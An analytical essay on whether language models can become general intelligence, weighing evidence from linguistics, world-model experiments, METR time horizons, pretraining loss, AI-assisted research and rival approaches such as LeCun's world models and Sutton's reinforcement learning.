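Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, criticise what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the argument that language models can't capture grammar because they learn statistics from strings of words. Grammar is hierarchical, with phrases inside other phrases, and Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple statistical models can't capture it. But the models he discussed were much simpler than today's language models, such as those that predict a word from the few words before it. Futrell and Mahowald compare the mistake to concluding that people can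 represent only sounds because they learn language by hearing it.

Turning statements into questions is a good test of whether a learner has picked up grammatical structure. "The dog that can swim has barked" becomes "Has the dog that can swim barked?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb to the front would produce "Can the dog that swim has barked?" In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that some networks learned this wrong rule. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same data with a different objective, and these learned the right one. A network trained only on strings can therefore learn structure that is not visible on their surface, though it doesn't always.

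Futrell and Mahowald are defending the models' grasp of language, not their ability to reason. But Riley makes the same kind of leap when he goes from what the models are trained on to what they can learn. He anticipates part of this objection, conceding that AI plays chess better than people by different means and might become intelligent in some way of its own. "Maybe!" he writes, but he sees no obvious reason to think that training on text will lead there. By then, his argument no longer depends on brain scans, and the way to settle it is to find out what language models have learned.

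### Good grammar and good reasoning

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, for example by writing "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is". Functional competence means using language to achieve things in the world, which may also require logic, factual knowledge or an understanding of other people. Someone who writes "Put the cake in the freezer for an hour so that it bakes" shows formal competence but not, on that occasion, functional competence.

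*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) summarises the position that language models were markedly worse at the functional side of language, where they reasoned falsely, invented facts and failed at complex social problems. Human disorders also show that people can be fluent without reasoning well. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that people with Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. This supports Riley better than the aphasia cases do, because it shows that fluent writing is poor evidence of good reasoning, though it doesn't show that a fluent writer reasons badly.

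Newer models have narrowed the gap, partly because developers no longer train them only to predict ordinary text. Fedorenko herself says in Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* that GPT-2, an early model, was fluent but weak at reasoning, and that later models also learned from huge collections of computer code, which the human brain doesn't process in its language areas. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), nobody yet knows whether the computation behind a model's written reasoning is linguistic, and some systems can reason without writing out any words.

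Riley also claims that if you take language away from a language model, you are left with "literally nothing at all". An experiment by Han and colleagues comes close to testing this. They gave six models 46 kinds of task involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Each problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They compared the two versions to estimate how much each artificial neuron contributed to the answer, then picked out the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task.

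Tasks of the same broad type shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks of different types shared 3.0%. The researchers then disrupted the neurons important for one task and tested the models on the others. Disrupting the neurons for a language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, much like people with very mild aphasia.

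So these models contain more than a model of language, and Riley's second premise is wrong about them. However, Han and colleagues analysed only problems that a model got right in both versions, so their result shows how models reason when they succeed but doesn't measure how often they succeed. A model could also have separate parts for different subjects without reasoning about any of them. The researchers tried to rule this out by testing GPT-2, whose vocabulary includes words for objects and feelings but which couldn't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but it didn't have separate parts for the three kinds of reasoning.

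In Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, the reasoning was sound but the write-up was unreadable, the reverse of the pattern Riley describes. Riley had also predicted that AI could only "remix and recycle" what people know because, unlike Einstein, it would never become dissatisfied with existing ideas. rollofthedice2 replies that Einstein built on Maxwell, Lorentz, Mach and others. The autumn's proofs are hard to dismiss as recycled common sense, but they answered questions that people had already posed, so they don't show whether a model could replace a whole scientific framework.

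### Looking for a model of the world

A system can give good answers about something without having an accurate internal model of it. Researchers have looked for such models in small networks, where the right answer is known exactly.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip their opponent's. The network was given only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. After training on 20 million artificial games, it predicted legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. The researchers then trained a second, small network to identify the contents of each square from the first one's internal activity. It misidentified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26% when the first network was untrained. When the researchers altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour, the predicted moves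 changed to suit the altered board. The network was therefore using something like a board to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 from a network trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time. But when they reconstructed the map its directions implied, they found streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. After they closed 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell to 67%.

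A year later, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best described its answers made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another, so the network had predicted the orbits without learning the law.

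Together, these experiments show that predicting sequences can produce an internal model of the world, but that the model may be only as good as the training task requires. That is a weakness in a system that has to cope with closed streets. The leading language models learn from many descriptions of the same world, including physics textbooks that state Newton's law, which the orbit network was not trained on. It is therefore harder to say how much of this applies to them.

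### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Riley has since made a narrower claim, quoted by rollofthedice2, that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient to deliver omniscient robots". He bases it on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, things people know how to do but can't easily explain, such as riding a bicycle.

rollofthedice2 answers that a detailed enough description lets a reader infer what riding involves. This is true up to a point. To turn left at speed, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Many cyclists do this without knowing it, but physicists have written it down, so a language model can explain it to them. Nobody learns to balance by reading the explanation, however. Whether that matters for AGI depends on whether the definition includes physical skills.

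Text conveys more about physical experience than many critics expected. Thorbecke writes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that a computer can't dip its toes in the ocean but can imitate an understanding of wet feet from what people have written. People who think language is enough often cite Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, but she is a weak example because she could still touch, smell and move about. Her teacher taught her the word "water" by spelling it into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other.

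Tacit knowledge also matters in work that is mostly mental. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say what has changed, and a school secretary may know which parents need a phone call instead of a letter. If nobody records what they notice, existing text won't contain it. This is the best remaining version of Riley's argument, and it doesn't depend on where the brain processes language.

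The argument also applies less to systems that learn from more than text. Developers can train models on images and sound. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, though so far it works best where a computer can check the result. A hospital could record its patients and what later happened to them, and a model might learn some of what the nurse knows. But somebody would have to collect those recordings first, and they would rarely show what would have happened if the nurse had acted differently.

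## Whether language models are a route to general intelligence

Training on text can teach a network to reason, but a network that reasons may still lack other abilities that AGI needs. AGI here means a machine that can do almost any cognitive task people can, including learning a new job over several weeks, with or without a body. Someone who says that language models lead to AGI could be making any of these claims:

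- The scale claim is that larger language models will become AGI by themselves, given more data and computing power but no other major change.
- The core claim is that a language model will be the central part of an AGI that also needs other things, such as a lasting memory or further kinds of training.
- The research claim is that language models will help researchers find whatever does produce AGI, even if it turns out not to be a language model.

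Hardly anyone defends the scale claim in that pure form. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, probably comes closest. He argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining and that later methods draw it out, but he accepts that letting models reason at length has drastically improved them. The leading companies add reinforcement learning and tools to their models, so they are in effect betting on the core claim. Patel suggested a version of that claim to Sutton, in which a language model goes on to learn from experience. On the research claim, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

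A sceptic about language models can accept the research claim, because researchers can use a language model to write the code for a quite different kind of system.

The claims need different evidence. The scale claim predicts that new abilities appear when pretraining improves and everything else stays the same. The core claim predicts that known gaps close when developers add parts or training to a language model. The research claim depends on whether AI speeds up research, including research on problems that nobody yet knows how to approach.

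### How long a task a model can finish

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at the research nonprofit METR proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The system itself may spend much less time on them.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. People do the tasks against the clock, and each model attempts each task about eight times. Researchers then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

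$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *β* is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, a quarter of the horizon, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An employer who can't check the work should care more about the 16 minutes than the 27 hours.

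Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of the best model of March 2025 at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so the two reports are reasonably consistent.

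The trend is more reliable than any single estimate on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the latest result anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so an error of this size would hardly change a forecast. The trend itself could still be distorted if METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

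### Extending the trend by a year

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then a year from now it will be

$$27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 27 \times 10.1 \approx 272 \text{ hours},$$

or nearly seven working weeks. If progress returned to the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the result would be about 89 hours, a little over two weeks.

That is long enough to learn many jobs, but the conclusion that AGI is a year away depends on the assumption that work in general resembles METR's tasks. This assumption matters much more than the doubling time, which changes the estimate by only a factor of three. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as software tasks, and most have a clear goal and a result that a computer can check.

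Data from real work inside AI companies give much lower figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data Google and OpenAI have released about tasks their own staff gave to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for impossible or ambiguous requests. Estimates based on METR's method are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Even if the OpenAI figure grew tenfold in a year, it would be under three hours.

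Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, only a three- or fourfold gap would remain. But Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend, and a fixed difference in human speed can't explain that. Staff may be giving agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Nobody has separated these effects, so the 272-hour figure is a reasonable forecast for tasks like METR's but a poor one for the work people do in a job.

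### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss is the average penalty, −ln *p*, that a model receives when predicting text it hasn't seen, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct next token. OpenAI published its figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%). A model that scored about 0.76 (47%) was the first to produce a stream of important mathematical results.

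Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

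So pretraining has not run out of improvements, as many people suspected it had in 2024 and 2025. The same data count against the scale claim, though. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, which came out within that period, got about twice GPT-4's score on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of that gain must have come from later training and from new inputs such as images and sound. (OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during those years, and if the figures don't correct for this they may hide some improvement.)

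Pachocki answers that later training brings out abilities that pretraining had already created. GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to build models that specialise in it. His answer is plausible for reasoning but hard to test in general, because one can call any ability "latent" after later training has produced it. A better test would be to name the ability in advance, but Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear at the next level.

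OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, so it would also be a mistake to read the fall as AI improving itself. gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If that is right, the current rate partly reflects catching up and may not last.

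### How much of AI research AI now does

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reports that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. People still decide what to work on and which results to believe. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents remain weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

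Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and on what counts as leading, so the increase is more informative than the 26% itself.

The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, people's share would have to fall to a tenth.

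The best outside estimate of the gain in speed is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They found that its models' scores on a composite of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and judged that AI's help with research now probably accounts for most of it. Staff told them that AI mostly assists people rather than working alone. Mowshowitz quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

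Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding needn't contradict METR's point about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. A doubling of speed is believable, but how much of it is due to AI is still uncertain.

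The speed-up is in abilities that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to check.

### Abilities that are still missing or weak

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can still keep notes, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored close to full marks on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning. But a job lasts much longer than a game, and after three months a new employee has picked up habits and a sense of what usually goes wrong, much of which would be hard to write down. It is not yet known whether notes can replace this kind of learning or whether the parameters will have to keep changing.

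Language models also need far more text than a child. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Yann LeCun replies that children see as well as hear. By his estimate a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two million bytes a second through the eyes:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

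That is about as much data as a large model's training text contains. But children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so the quantity of visual data can't explain the difference. Another common reply is that evolution did much of a child's learning in advance. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so evolution can't have passed on much detail, but it may have passed on a very good way of learning.

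The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, thinks the underlying problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That would rule them out as AGI under Chollet's definition, which requires learning as efficiently as people do. Poor generalization matters less if the question is only what models will be able to do. METR's researchers looked for obstacles to progress at Anthropic in 2026 and saw no sign that a data shortage would hold it back in the next 12 months, though they weren't confident that they had understood every bottleneck.

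Language models' abilities are still uneven, even within one company's research. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Work without a clear specification is a more serious weakness. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff judged the designs and did not find a single one useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at evaluation design, where the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reach "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly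 below it. Most people couldn't design a useful AI evaluation either, but an automated AI researcher would need to do tasks like this.

Language models are furthest behind in physical action. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Making coffee falls outside the definition of AGI used here, but METR also found a gap in using a computer by sight, which is part of ordinary office work. Horizons there were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models misread the screen. Newer models have probably improved on both, but the gap is large enough that a horizon in one field is a poor guide to the horizon in another.

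### Researchers who would take another route

LeCun thinks language is the wrong place to start. In a 2022 essay, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. According to the summary of his view in *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), language models lack grounding, planning and interaction with the physical world. LeCun wants to build world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the machine's own actions. A machine with such a model can predict the outcomes of several possible actions and choose the one with the best predicted outcome.

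He also thinks it's wasteful to predict every detail. When a car approaches a junction, a system should predict whether it will stop, without predicting how each leaf on the trees behind it will move. His designs therefore predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of its pixels. In 2025 researchers at Meta, including LeCun, trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and the arms often picked up an object and put it somewhere else successfully.

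This is a real alternative, and the coffee result suggests that it addresses a real weakness. It is now a weaker argument against language models, because developers train them on images and sound as well as text. LeCun's objection to "language alone" therefore counts against the scale claim more than the core claim. He could still be right that predicting tokens is an inefficient way to learn physics, but no world model has yet come close to the breadth of a language model.

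Sutton's objection to language models is about goals. He told Patel that a language model learns to say what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts, and changes its behaviour when the result differs from its prediction. Predicting text does not make any outcome better than another for the model. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, since a model rewarded for a correct proof learns from the results of its own attempts. The remaining problem is that this learning mostly stops when the developer releases the model. A company could in principle solve it by building on a language model. Sutton expects this to be harder than starting afresh, and no published result yet settles whether he is right.

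In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that predicting from past data, as AI does, falls short of human thinking, because people can form beliefs that go beyond the data, or even against it, and then look for evidence. For example, at the end of the nineteenth century, failed attempts and the views of eminent scientists suggested that heavier-than-air machines would never fly. A system trained on the writings of the time would have predicted the same. The Wright brothers had a theory that broke flight down into problems such as lift and steering, and they used it to choose their experiments.

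A language model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had largely believed, so the strong form of Felin and Holweg's argument, that language models can only repeat the prevailing view in their training data, is wrong. The result doesn't refute a weaker form of the argument, because a mathematician can test an idea by reasoning alone, while the Wrights had to decide what to build and measure. Designing evaluations is closer to the Wrights' work, and the models did badly at it in METR's tests.

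Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly in The Yale Review that AI's intelligence is "jagged". A person's skill at one task is a good guide to their skill at similar tasks, but this isn't true of AI. She argues that benchmarks hide the problem, because models may have seen similar questions in training or may get the right answer for the wrong reason. She also points out that people seek out information because they are curious and care about the consequences of what they do, while a language model has no body and no desires of its own.

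Most of Mitchell's examples come from older models, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 show the same jaggedness. Naam's figures support Mitchell's view that benchmark scores overstate what models can do at work. Jaggedness alone doesn't rule out AGI, because a machine whose weakest abilities were all at the human level would be an AGI even if its strongest were a thousand times better. Mitchell's point about curiosity is harder to assess. Developers can reward a model for seeking information, and it isn't obvious that the model would also have to care about what it finds.

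### What surveys and forecasters say

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two-thirds worked in universities and just over half were in North America. The respondents chose to take part, so they weren't a random sample of AI researchers.

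The survey's wording leaves it unclear what the 76% were rejecting. If "current approaches" meant pretraining ever larger models, they were rejecting the scale claim, and progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 supports their view. If it meant everything the companies were doing, including reinforcement learning, they were also doubting the core claim. At the time, the first models trained to reason at length were only months old. Since then, the METR horizon has grown from about an hour to 27 hours, and language models have proved famous conjectures. None of this shows that the 76% were wrong, because AGI in the sense used here hasn't arrived, but the survey is poor evidence of what the same people would say today.

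The Forecasting Research Institute asked a different question in April and May 2026. It polled experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are late partly because the standard is so high. They depend on the last occupation in which AI meets it, and a machine could be an AGI on most definitions long before it outperformed 90th-percentile judges and psychotherapists. The poll also came before the autumn's proofs and METR's report on Anthropic.

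A respondent could, without contradiction, doubt that scaling will yield AGI and still expect AGI in ten years, because the society asked about scaling, while the institute asked when AGI would arrive.

Some forecasters who follow the companies closely now give much earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, saying that the "intelligence explosion" will apparently happen in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

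These forecasts depend mostly on the claim that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. They also rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each forecaster had reached the date independently. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic complained that METR's report leaves out too much, and that Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

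### How far each claim is warranted

The scale claim is not warranted. The largest known improvement in a model's breadth came while the loss hardly changed, and a lower loss does not by itself let a model keep learning on the job. Pretraining clearly matters, though, and the fall in loss since early 2026 may bring abilities that nobody has predicted.

The core claim is a reasonable bet. Developers have repeatedly closed gaps that critics had called fundamental, such as reasoning at length and playing unfamiliar games, by adding something to a language model. The remaining gaps are harder to close this way because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. The core claim will be much stronger if, over the next year or two, models improve at vaguely specified, weeks-long work as they did at checkable tasks. If results on such work stall while the METR horizon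 keeps growing, LeCun's or Sutton's route will look better.

The modest form of the research claim is already true, since language models do a substantial part of the work at two leading companies and probably speed it up. It is less certain that they will help find whatever is missing. Faster work brings AGI closer if known methods can reach it, but if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the models' usefulness depends on whether they can help choose a new direction, which is the part of research at which they are still weakest.
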